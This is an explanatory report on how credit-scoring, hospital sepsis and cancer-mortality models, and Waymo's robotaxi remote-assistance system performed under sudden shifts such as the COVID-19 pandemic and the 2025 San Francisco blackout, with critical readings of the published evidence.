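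The population stability index compares the share of customers in each score band with earlier shares, so it could reveal movement between bands but not the extra risk.

### How loans from 2020 to 2022 performed

Credit scores overstated the risk of default at first. FICO, which sells a widely used US score, tracks how many people with a given score repay for each one who defaults. That ratio peaked in the first years of the pandemic and later fell back towards its earlier level.

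Lenders' caution also kept delinquency down. Goodman and colleagues report that applicants in the lowest-scoring quarter were much less likely to obtain new credit early in the pandemic. Car loans to people with low scores remained scarce into 2021, and a Federal Reserve note (2022) suggests that this scarcity partly explains the low delinquency on car debt.

Newer loans then began to perform worse than the borrowers' credit scores predicted. Credit cards and personal loans opened in mid-2021 had delinquency rates typical of borrowers with scores 25 points lower. For car loans, the difference was 10 points. Fox Business' *Loan delinquencies could be early sign of economic trouble* took these figures from a Wall Street Journal report in 2023.

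The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Credit card delinquencies are higher than in 2019* attributes the rise in card delinquency partly to lenders, which loosened their standards slightly in 2021 and 2022, and partly to pandemic aid and forced saving, which raised credit scores. A lender that kept its minimum score unchanged was therefore accepting riskier borrowers. Banking Exchange's *Increased credit card delinquency rates caused by lenders taking more risk* adds that lenders who ignored the change in scores may not have realised this.

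Looser lending standards can explain only part of the problem. The Boston Fed's *Are Recently Issued Credit Card Accounts More Risky?* found that people who got new cards in 2021 and 2022 had lower scores than those who got them just before the pandemic. Lower scores would raise the total number of defaults, but they do not explain why borrowers did worse than others with the same score.

Borrowers whose credit scores had recently improved are a more likely explanation for the rise in card delinquencies, which began at the end of 2021. Sánchez and Mori (2023), in *The Role of Credit Scores in the Recent Rise*, found that the share of people who had recently improved their score to 600 or more grew most between mid-2021 and the end of 2022. Auto Remarketing's *TransUnion study* reports that borrowers who had recently moved into a safer tier were more likely to fall back. Some would fall back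 in ordinary times too, so the size of the pandemic's effect is uncertain.

The economy also changed. A Federal Reserve note (2024) shows that delinquency on credit cards and car loans has risen across the range of credit scores since 2021. High inflation could have caused this, but so could borrowers moving up into each score band from lower ones. Breeden found that mortgages made from 2022 to 2024 were also riskier than their scores implied. He attributes this to a sudden rise in interest rates, which changed who applied for loans.

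Delinquency on credit cards and car loans had begun to level off by the third quarter of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve (2025). The effects of relief on credit files lasted longer for student loans. *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (Liberty Street Economics, March 2025) estimated that more than nine million borrowers would be exposed when negative reporting of overdue payments resumed.

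### Did scores still rank borrowers correctly?

Early in the pandemic, score developers predicted that credit scores would still rank borrowers by risk but would lose their calibration. Experian's *Validating Consumer Credit Scores in a Time of Extreme Uncertainty* advised lenders that they might need to adjust the default rate they associated with each score. FICO made a similar prediction, based partly on the 2008 recession and on Texas during Hurricane Harvey.

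FICO later reported that its score still separated good from bad risks strongly, but its article gives no Gini coefficient. VantageScore, a competitor whose latest model uses some machine learning, does publish figures, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Period | Existing accounts | New loans |
|---|---|---|
| February 2018 to February 2020 | 80.5 | 69.9 |
| June 2020 to June 2022 | 77.0 | 70.1 |

The figures in the first row come from VantageScore (2021) and those in the second from VantageScore (2023). Ranking power fell by 3.5 points on existing accounts and hardly changed on new loans. This is consistent with forbearance hiding missed payments on debts people already had.

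Both developers have a commercial interest in showing that their scores work. VantageScore also warns against comparing periods, because many accounts were still in deferment and lenders were not reporting late payments on them. A score can look accurate if a borrower's financial trouble is missing from both the data used to calculate the score and the data used to test it. The second test probably uses scores from June 2020, so it reveals little about the higher scores lenders saw in 2021.

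### Upstart's loans

The US company Upstart uses a machine learning model to set the terms of personal loans that banks and investors fund. In March 2022 an analyst at Wedbush Securities warned that bundles of its 2021 loans were deteriorating faster than bundles of its 2018 to 2020 loans, according to S&P Global (2022).

In *Update on Upstart's Credit Performance and Funding Model* (Girouard, 2022), Upstart's chief executive responds to such doubts by distinguishing the model's ranking of loans from its calibration. He argues that the model had never been more accurate at telling good loans from bad. Across almost two million loans, default rates rose steadily with Upstart's risk grade, while people with the same grade but different FICO scores defaulted at fairly similar rates. He attributes the higher losses to the end of stimulus in late 2021, which raised defaults on most kinds of loan,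 and says that no risk model could reliably predict such policy changes.

Upstart made this comparison itself, using loans it had already approved and graded. It supports the claim about ranking, but investors also needed an accurate estimate of the level of risk, because that determines the interest rate. The loans sold to institutional investors usually went to riskier borrowers. Upstart expected 12 quarterly batches of these loans to beat their targets and five to miss them. Every batch that banks had kept from 2018 to 2021 was on course to meet its target.

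Some funders stopped or reduced their lending, and Upstart forecast a 25% drop in revenue for the next quarter. The company now publishes a monthly estimate of how far the economy raises defaults on its loans above a fixed baseline. Upstart (2026) put the figure at 1.53 on 3 November 2026, meaning 53% more defaults than the baseline. Outsiders cannot easily check this estimate, because defaults caused by a flaw in the model could look like the effect of a weak economy.

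### How banks responded

The Bank of England surveyed banks about machine learning in August 2020. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) reports that about 35% of them, or about nine of 26, said the pandemic had made their models perform worse. The 26 banks hold around 88% of UK bank assets. The researchers suggest that rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance forced banks to recalibrate both machine learning and traditional models.

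The survey collected banks' opinions on whether an effect was large or small, but no error rates, and the question covered everything from credit models to fraud detection. With five months of data, few banks could have known how their newest loans would turn out. The true share of affected models could therefore be higher or lower than 35%.

Half the banks thought machine learning had become more important, and none thought it had become less so. Smaller banks also made more use of models and data from outside suppliers. Bholat and colleagues warn that banks using the same supplier's model could all make the same mistake. A follow-up, the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021), recommends checking models continuously, because occasional validation is not enough when conditions change this quickly.

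Breeden reports that many lenders replaced their advanced scores with small decision trees that used a credit bureau's score. This removed the advanced models' errors, but lenders still depended on bureau scores that pandemic relief had raised, so the trees shared a weakness with the models they replaced.

The UK government avoided the problem for Bounce Back Loans, an emergency programme for businesses. It guaranteed 100% of each loan, and lenders did not assess whether applicants were creditworthy. Businesses had made more than 1.6 million applications by October 2020. Banks later had to use machine learning to find the riskier loans.

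### Removing the pandemic from training data

Lenders who build new scores have to decide what to do with loans from 2020 and 2021. Most either leave those years out or include them unchanged, according to Breeden. He proposes keeping the data but subtracting the effect of the pandemic, with a method from epidemiology called age-period-cohort analysis. It splits a loan's risk into three parts:

log-odds of default = F(age of the loan) + G(date it began) + H(calendar date)

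The log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of default. F describes how risk changes as a loan ages, and G describes the quality of the loans made at a particular time. H describes the conditions that all borrowers faced on a given date, including relief. Breeden estimates H from the defaults, so he does not need to know what caused them.

He then fits the credit score to data with one row per loan per month:

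log-odds of default = F + H + c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + …

Each s is a fact about the loan or borrower, such as the credit score at the start or the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Each c is the weight the model learns for it. F and H stay fixed, so the weights mostly describe differences between borrowers whose loans were the same age on the same date. Raising H by 1 multiplies everyone's odds of default by about 2.7. A default in a month when H is high is therefore weaker evidence against the borrower than one in a calm month.

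Breeden tested this on 30-year fixed-rate mortgages from Fannie Mae, a US company that buys home loans from lenders. He estimated F, G and H from loans going back to 1999 and trained scores on loans from 2016 onwards, in two-year blocks. He counted a loan as in default the first time it was 60 days late. The table gives Gini coefficients without and with the correction, from a March 2025 draft of his paper.

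| Score trained on | Tested on 2016–17 | 2018–19 | 2020–21 | 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | 0.60 / 0.65 | 0.59 / 0.59 | 0.46 / 0.73 | 0.54 / 0.52 |
| 2018–19 | 0.60 / 0.65 | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.45 / 0.73 | 0.55 / 0.52 |
| 2020–21 | 0.58 / 0.59 | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.47 / 0.74 | 0.51 / 0.50 |
| 2022–23 | 0.56 / 0.62 | 0.56 / 0.57 | 0.42 / 0.74 | 0.56 / 0.54 |

The correction raised the coefficient by about 0.28 in 2020–21 and made little difference in most other periods. Tests on mortgages from Freddie Mac, a similar company, showed the same pattern at a lower level. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, performed only slightly better than the regression.

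The large gain more likely comes from the test design than from the better training Breeden credits. The tests gave the models the actual value of H for each month, which a lender in 2020 would have had to forecast. If the coefficients compare loans across different months, as the one-row-per-month data suggest, a model can use H to identify the months with many defaults and score well without ranking borrowers any better. Breeden argues that removing the pandemic's effect helps the model learn lasting differences between borrowers, but the gain is just as large for scores trained on 2016–17, when there was no pandemic effect to remove.

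Scores trained on pandemic loans are a fairer test of whether the correction makes such data useful. On the other three periods, these scores did about as well without the correction (0.58, 0.56 and 0.51) as with it (0.59, 0.53 and 0.50). For 2022–23, an uncorrected score trained on 2018–19 did better than either, at 0.55. A lender with similar data would have lost little by leaving out the pandemic loans. Breeden says banks' private data on cards, car loans and personal loans show larger benefits, but those results are unpublished.

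The uncorrected scores also ranked 2020–21 loans much less accurately than those of other years, and the drop in accuracy was larger than VantageScore reported. The definition of default may partly explain this. Mortgage servicers reported paused loans to investors as delinquent. If Fannie Mae's data followed that practice, a borrower with a high score who paused payments for two months as a precaution would count as having defaulted.

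The method also needs an assumption to separate its three parts, because a loan's age is always the calendar date minus its start date. If defaults rise steadily, the data cannot show whether conditions are getting worse or each year's new loans are riskier. Breeden assumes that H, the effect of calendar date, has no long-term trend. That is reasonable for 25 years of data with several recessions, but a lender with a short history would need other information, such as economic data.

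H also adds the same amount to every borrower's log-odds. Breeden found no clear difference between groups with different scores, but nearly 30% of mortgage borrowers with low scores entered forbearance at some point, compared with 13% of all mortgage borrowers. The correction applies to outcomes and not inputs, so a borrower whose score rose because a paused loan appeared as current still enters the training data with the higher score.

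## Hospital sepsis alerts in the first COVID-19 wave

In the spring of 2020, a widely used sepsis model began to send far more alerts. Researchers published the number of alerts but not how many were correct, although hospitals usually find out within days whether a patient has sepsis.

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and fluids. Each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to research cited in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026).

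### What the model takes in and what an alert asks for

Epic Systems, which supplies electronic patient records to more than half of US hospitals, released the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The company built it using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

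Version 1 is a logistic regression that adds up fixed weights for the items in a patient's record and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. One of its inputs is whether the patient has received antibiotics, even though a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection. Version 2, released in 2022, uses age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, nurses' assessments, medication, procedures and earlier care.

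The score is a patient's percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours, according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Michigan's hospital set its alert threshold at 6, and many others use 5 or 6. An alert prompts a nurse or doctor to check the patient again and decide whether to order tests or start treatment. Even if the score is perfectly calibrated, a patient who scores 6 has a 94% chance of not developing sepsis in those six hours, so a low threshold produces many false alerts. Hospitals accept them because missing a case is worse than an unnecessary check, but staff need time to do the checks.

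Severe COVID-19, like sepsis, causes fever, rapid breathing and sometimes organ failure. The first wave changed the mix of patients (covariate shift), because hospitals cancelled planned operations and admitted people with severe COVID-19. It also changed how signs such as fever related to sepsis (concept shift). A fever was now less likely to come from a bacterial infection, but it still added the same amount to the model's sepsis score.

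Version 1 of the Epic sepsis model was already sensitive to the mix of patients. It performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis, which makes false alerts harder to define. The definition most researchers use requires organ dysfunction and a suspected infection, which need not be bacterial. An alert for a COVID-19 patient with failing kidneys could be correct and still prompt staff to give antibiotics, which do nothing against a virus.

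### Alerts in 24 hospitals

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, collected version 1's scores from four US health systems between November 2019 and April 2020. They aligned the hospitals' records by the date of the first COVID-19 case and counted a patient as generating an alert on any day their score reached 6.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
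|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% between the third week before the first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, while the number of patients fell by 35%. At first, the share of patients with an alert rose mainly because the hospitals had fewer patients. Then, in one week, alerts rose by 31% while the number of patients barely changed.

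Cancelled operations cannot explain the whole increase. Even if none of the 3,525 absent patients would have set off an alert, the remaining 6,634 would have generated only the same 953 alerts a day as before, a rate of 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker than usual or had a different illness.

The rise was widespread among the larger hospitals, while results at smaller ones varied. The study applied the same threshold at every hospital and counted at most one alert per patient per day, so its totals may differ from the number of messages staff received.

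Wong and colleagues did not check which of these patients had sepsis, so the study cannot show whether the model became less accurate. It measures how much work the model created when hospitals had little spare capacity.

### True alerts and staff time

Version 1 was inaccurate before the pandemic. At a threshold of 6, it caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis (its precision), according to an earlier evaluation that Dutta and colleagues cite.

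An example with invented numbers shows how that figure could have changed. On an ordinary day, a hospital has 600 patients, 18 of whom are developing sepsis. The model flags 6 of the 18 and 48 of the other 582. In the pandemic, the hospital has 390 patients, and 18 are still developing sepsis. The model still flags 6 of them but now flags 72 of the other 372, because many have COVID-19 and look septic. Each alert takes a nurse 10 minutes to check, and the day has two 12-hour shifts.

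| Illustrative situation | Alerts per day | True alerts | Share true | Checking time per shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pandemic | 54 | 6 | 11% | 270 minutes |
| More non-septic patients look septic | 78 | 6 | 8% | 390 minutes |
| Every extra alert is true | 78 | 30 | 38% | 390 minutes |

In the second row, staff spend two more hours per shift and find no additional cases. If putting on protective clothing adds five minutes to each check, the total reaches 585 minutes, more than twice the original workload. Some of the nurses may also have been off sick because of the pandemic.

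The last row has the same number of patients and alerts as the second, so a study could not distinguish the two rows by counting only patients and alerts. If the model still caught a third of cases, 30 true alerts would mean that 90 of the 390 patients were developing sepsis. That is plausible only if severe COVID-19 counts as sepsis. Even then, checking the alerts would take just as long.

Other hospital models did lose precision in the first wave. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* tested models that predict death after surgery at a single hospital. Some ranked patients almost as well as before, but the trade-off between catching deaths and avoiding false alarms became much worse. Death after surgery is rare, as sepsis is, so a small rise in the error rate among healthy patients can make false alerts far outnumber true ones.

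### Michigan switches the model off

Nurses at the University of Michigan reported that the number of alerts had become unmanageable. The hospital paused them in April 2020, three to four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient. Alerts in the 24-hospital study rose most steeply at about that point. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that a committee overseeing the hospital's clinical AI decided to pause the alerts.

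Finlayson and colleagues call the alerts spurious and write that the pandemic had fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. This judgement comes from people close to the decision, including Karandeep Singh, who led the hospital's committee and co-wrote both the letter and the 24-hospital study. Neither publication gives the share of alerts that were false. The committee did not need that figure to act, because even accurate alerts are of limited use if staff cannot respond to them.

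Switching off a model also removes its correct alerts, which matters less if staff would have noticed those patients anyway. For version 1, the loss was probably small. Dutta and colleagues cite a study in which the model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when only predictions made before treatment began were counted. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it, so random guessing would get 0.50. Much of the model's apparent skill had come from patients whom doctors were already treating.

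*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, however, pooled 18 studies and found that patients had a 19% lower risk of death where an alert system was in use. The studies covered many different systems, and hospitals often improve other parts of sepsis care when they introduce alerts, so the alerts may account for only part of the difference. Nobody has published a comparison of Michigan's sepsis patients before and after the pause.

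The hospital had less drastic options:

- **Raise the threshold.** Epic, responding to criticism of version 1's accuracy, said that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses because it produces fewer false positives, as Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports. This would have helped less if COVID-19 patients had very high scores too.
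- **Silence repeat alerts.** A hospital can suppress further alerts for the same patient for several hours. That saves time but leaves the remaining alerts no more accurate.
- **Let the model abstain.** Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, describe a sepsis model that marks unfamiliar patients as indeterminate. In a pandemic it might abstain on exactly the patients who fill the wards, which would spare staff the false alerts but leave them without a prediction.

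Michigan later resumed using version 1's alerts, then moved to version 2 in November 2024. The pause took weeks to arrange and depended on complaints from nurses and a committee with the authority to act.

### A cancer model that missed more patients

A model can also fail by sending too few alerts. The University of Pennsylvania's health system uses a model to estimate a cancer patient's risk of dying within 180 days. If the risk is above 10%, the doctor gets a prompt to consider discussing the patient's wishes for future care.

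*Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examined 237,336 appointments from 2019 and 2020. Before the pandemic, the algorithm flagged 58.8% of the patients who went on to die within 180 days. From June to December 2020 it flagged 42.3%, although the patients' age, other illnesses and overall death rate had hardly changed.

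The share of appointments with no recent laboratory tests rose from 17.7% to 24.1%. Patients without tests had an average predicted risk of 1.5%, compared with 14.0% for those with tests. The increase in missing tests resembles the missingness shift that Zhou and colleagues describe.

Missing tests explain only part of the change. If average scores for appointments with and without tests had each stayed the same, the 6.4-percentage-point rise in the share without tests would have lowered the overall average by 0.064 × 12.5, or 0.8 points, but it fell by 2.2 points. Appointments by phone or video rose from almost none to 26.4%, but their average score was only 0.9 points below that of in-person visits, so they explain little of the drop. Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that changes they could not measure, such as in how far patients' cancer had spread, may have contributed.

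The model uses tests from the previous six months, which helps explain why the problem outlasted the first lockdown. A test that a patient skipped in April was still missing from the record in September. Appointments without recent tests were more common from June to December than from March to May. Scores began to return to normal towards the end of 2020.

The journal version of the study, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer (2022)*, adds that calibration and ranking power did not decline markedly. A model can keep most of its ranking power and still miss more patients at a fixed 10% threshold, because a small drop in every score moves patients who were just above the threshold below it. A lower threshold might have caught some of them.

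Missing prompts are harder to notice than extra alerts. Michigan's nurses noticed the extra alerts within weeks, but oncologists could not see which patients the model had stopped flagging, and the deaths that would reveal the error could take six months. The study does not report how many patients missed a conversation because no prompt appeared, and some doctors will have raised the subject without one.

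Not every cancer model drifted for so long. *Prospective Comparison of Medical Oncologists and a Machine Learning Model* reports that another organisation's model ranked patients less well in late spring 2020 but improved that summer. *Stage Migration, Treatment Patterns, and Machine Learning-Based Prediction of 12-Month Mortality* describes a lung cancer model that stayed calibrated through the COVID-19 years. It uses only information available at diagnosis, so appointments missed later could not leave gaps in its inputs, but its data exclude people who were never diagnosed.

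### Later versions and stability over time

Version 2 of the Epic model uses many small decision trees, and hospitals fit it to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems between 2023 and 2025, with each version's threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

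| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

Version 2 was better at every site, but staff would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within 12 hours. The alert threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A threshold that suits one hospital can therefore be badly wrong for another, and presumably for the same hospital after its mix of patients suddenly changes.

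Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 at Mass General Brigham, one of the health systems in the 2021 study, without showing staff the scores. They found no drift from March to August 2024, but no disaster disrupted the hospitals in those months. The model ranked patients less well in units where they were sicker. Its AUROC for predicting sepsis in the next eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. It might therefore perform worse in a pandemic, when a wave of severe illness would make patients across the hospital more like those in intensive care.

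Sepsis models also lose accuracy slowly without a disaster. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested an intensive care model trained on patients from 2008 to 2010 on patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, the model missed one more case of sepsis and raised seven more false alarms than it had on patients from the earlier period.

Some models' performance changed little during the pandemic. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury, trained on older records from two German hospitals and tested on data up to 2021. The sepsis and delirium models lost some calibration, but they ranked patients by risk about as well as before, and alerts did not surge. The hospitals had their own models, which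 may have helped. One hospital also specialises in heart disease and diabetes, so its patients may have changed less. But the tests compared whole years, so they could have missed a surge that lasted a few weeks.

A much larger study, *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025), examined a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to predict hospital admission or death within 90 days. It analysed about 5 million veterans a year and found no significant drift in scores from 2016 to 2018. But the share of flagged veterans who were admitted or died fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores, adding about 18,000 false positives.

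Most of that decline probably has little to do with how well the model ranks patients. The model flags the riskiest tenth of veterans however many fall ill, and the share of veterans who were admitted or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. Even if the model had kept catching 48% of these cases, as it did at the start, the share of correct flags would have fallen to about 14.4%. The timing also weakens the link to COVID-19, because the share of correct flags was already down to 15.7% for scores from December 2019, whose 90-day follow-up ended in March 2020.

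More than 100 healthcare organisations were still running version 1 of the Epic model in August 2025, compared with 95 running version 2, according to figures Epic gave Wong and colleagues for their 2026 study.

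## Robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout and floods

When nurses at Michigan could not keep up with sepsis alerts, the hospital switched the alerts off. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco also overloaded the people who check robotaxis' decisions, and the cars stood in the street until someone answered.

The cars belong to Waymo, a driverless taxi company that is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Waymo had more than 2,500 cars at the time, in and around San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

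### What a car does at a dark traffic signal

Waymo's software treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. Sometimes it also sends a confirmation request to remote assistance, a team that checks whether the car can safely proceed. The team gives the car guidance but does not drive it. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which oversees paid rides in driverless cars, Waymo (2026) explained that the car waits for a reply, which usually comes quickly.

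Waymo introduced these checks early on, when it had far fewer cars, according to its blog post about the blackout, *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Its lawyer told the California Public Utilities Commission that the design was biased towards requesting confirmation and had worked in smaller outages (CPUC, *Reporter's Transcript*, 2026).

Dark traffic signals are normally a rare input, but the blackout made them common. The right response was still to treat each one as a four-way stop, so this was mainly a covariate shift. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, which suggests that the software could handle most of them. But all the cars relied on the same remote staff, so a check that is quick when one car requests it can take much longer when hundreds of cars request one at once.

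### From the substation fire to the stopped cars

A fire at a substation run by PG&E, the local utility, cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, Fortune reported. The timeline below draws on Waymo's filing, the city's reply in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), and text messages that the San Francisco Chronicle obtained, which appear in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026).

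| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | First signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 pm | Waymo's own facilities lose power, and it starts calling cars back |
| 4:00 pm | Waymo tells the Chronicle it is still serving the city |
| About 5:00 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual level |
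| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped car blocks its way |
| 5:32 pm | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, where a stopped car blocks one unit |
| 5:46 pm | The mayor texts Waymo's co-chief executive about the blocked unit |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | Reports of stopped cars reach their peak |

Some signals were dark two hours before the fire department sent anyone to the substation. Neither filing explains the gap.

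From about 5 pm, the cars sent requests faster than the remote staff could answer them, and some cars stood still at dark junctions while they waited. They added to already heavy traffic and got in the way of buses, fire engines and an ambulance.

Firefighters had to move the car at the substation to make room for other crews at the fire that caused the blackout. They found it more than two and a half hours before the surge in requests, so the backlog probably doesn't explain why it had stopped. The city gives no reason for the stop and does not suggest that the car made the blackout longer.

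The clearest case of harm is the ambulance blocked by a Waymo car. Staff first called Waymo at 5:28 pm, and called again at 5:55 to ask when a recovery team would arrive. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The city's filing does not mention what happened to the patient.

The first fire crew reached Grant Avenue within four minutes, but a Waymo car blocked a following unit. The city had sent driverless car companies two messages telling them to avoid the area. A dispatcher who phoned about the car was still on hold 21 minutes after the first message.

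Between about 3 and 8 pm, San Francisco's 911 dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. They spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. The calls would have occupied one person for only about half of the five hours, so either few people were answering the hotline or many others were calling it.

The hotline should have been a backup for when remote assistance failed. But Waymo told city supervisors that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on the hotline, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. This was a common-cause failure, and it also affected the city's emergency services. Dispatchers received 3,978 emergency calls, against a daily average of 2,785, and the fire department received 58% more calls than on an average day. Most of the 911 calls had nothing to do with robotaxis, but those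 that did added to an already heavy load.

### Stops, cars and incidents

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars entered or were already in the blackout area. They made 1,593 stops that met the Commission's definition of a "stoppage event", which is a stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. These figures come from Waymo's filing, and the city's filing repeats them.

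Some coverage mistook the number of stops for the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and SFCTA refers to over 1,500 stalled cars. Both figures are impossible because only 829 cars were there. The average was about two stops per car, although some cars may have stopped many times and others never. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) correctly reports nearly 1,600 stoppages.

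Waymo says the total includes stops caused by congestion, erratic drivers and ordinary traffic, as well as stops at dark signals. It adds that without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be sure the car needed help.

More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, so at most 63 ended with someone retrieving the car. KQED reports that Waymo knew of 62 such retrievals. Some of the retrieved cars were parked out of the way of traffic. The 96% figure does not measure how long the cars blocked the streets, because a car that drove on after three minutes counts the same as one that drove on after an hour. Waymo has told regulators more about the stops in confidence. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reported that the company initially withheld even the number of stops as a trade secret. Waymo also declined to tell the supervisors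 how long the cars had obstructed traffic.

The city counted incidents rather than stops, and found 42 involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The reports came from calls to 911 and 311 (the city's non-emergency line), fire department leaders and transit operators. The city merged repeated calls about the same incident and left out complaints that gave no location. Reports of about a fifth of the incidents mentioned emergency services, and a quarter of the incidents involved more than one car. In seven incidents, Waymo cars blocked public transit vehicles, one of which was 41 minutes late.

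These reports probably miss many incidents, because staff put their normal duties ahead of paperwork. Controllers at the transit agency described more blocked vehicles than they wrote down. But videos of stranded Waymos were spreading online that evening, which may have made people more likely to report one.

Waymo and the city also disagree about what happened:

- **Cars moved by first responders.** Waymo knows of two. The city documented at least four incidents in which first responders moved driverless cars, and thinks the true number is higher.
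- **Blocked emergency vehicles.** Waymo's lawyer told the Commission on 9 January that stops in front of emergency vehicles had been few and short. The city's records list three, including the one that delayed the ambulance by 40 minutes.
- **When the streets cleared.** At 8:24 pm, Waymo's co-chief executive texted the mayor that all locations were clear and had been since before 7 pm, though she added that her teams were still finding new ones. The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 pm.

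The first difference may be a matter of definition, since the city might count a car that a firefighter guided out of the way by hand signals. The second could have arisen because Waymo's lawyer spoke before the company had finished reviewing its logs. Both sides also had something to gain. San Francisco wanted stricter rules and more data, while Waymo argued that the blackout raised no safety issue for the Commission to address.

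### How a small shortage of staff becomes a long wait

A queue grows whenever requests arrive faster than people can clear them. If λ is the number of requests arriving per minute and μ is the number that staff can clear, then after t minutes:

backlog = (λ − μ) × t

wait for a new request = backlog / μ

Waymo has not published either rate, so these numbers are illustrative. Suppose 400 cars are driving in the blackout area and each reaches a dark signal every four minutes, which makes 100 crossings a minute. Suppose also that four operators each clear one request a minute.

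| Crossings with a request | Requests per minute | Cars waiting after 30 minutes | Wait for a new request | Cars waiting after 60 minutes | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3 | 1 or 2 | About 30 seconds | 1 or 2 | About 30 seconds |
| 5% | 5 | 30 | 7.5 minutes | 60 | 15 minutes |
| 6% | 6 | 60 | 15 minutes | 120 | 30 minutes |

In the middle row, each car sends a request at one dark signal in 20 (5%), or about once every 80 minutes. Together, the cars send slightly more requests than the operators can handle, so the wait keeps growing during the surge. After about four minutes, a new request waits a minute for an operator and takes another minute to clear, so every later request becomes a stoppage event. If the cars sent requests at 3% of dark signals, the same four operators would have time to spare. A company could therefore see no problem in several small outages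 and then face long delays in one that was only moderately larger.

The formula overestimates long backlogs because a waiting car sends no new requests. After correcting for this, the backlog in the middle row levels off at about 80 cars, each waiting 20 minutes. A fifth of the fleet would be standing still. In real traffic, the stopped cars would also hold up other vehicles, which could lead to more requests.

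Delays also outlast the surge. If 60 cars are waiting when new requests fall to one a minute, the operators need another 20 minutes to clear the backlog. This may help explain why reports to the city peaked after Waymo suspended its service. After the rides ended, the cars still had to find somewhere to park or drive back past the same dark signals.

The order in which operators answer requests also matters. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. If five cars are stuck in a lane, answering the second car first doesn't help, because only the front car can move. Smith suggests that sorting and assigning requests poorly could cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. He offers this as speculation, and he wrote most of his post before Waymo confirmed the backlog.

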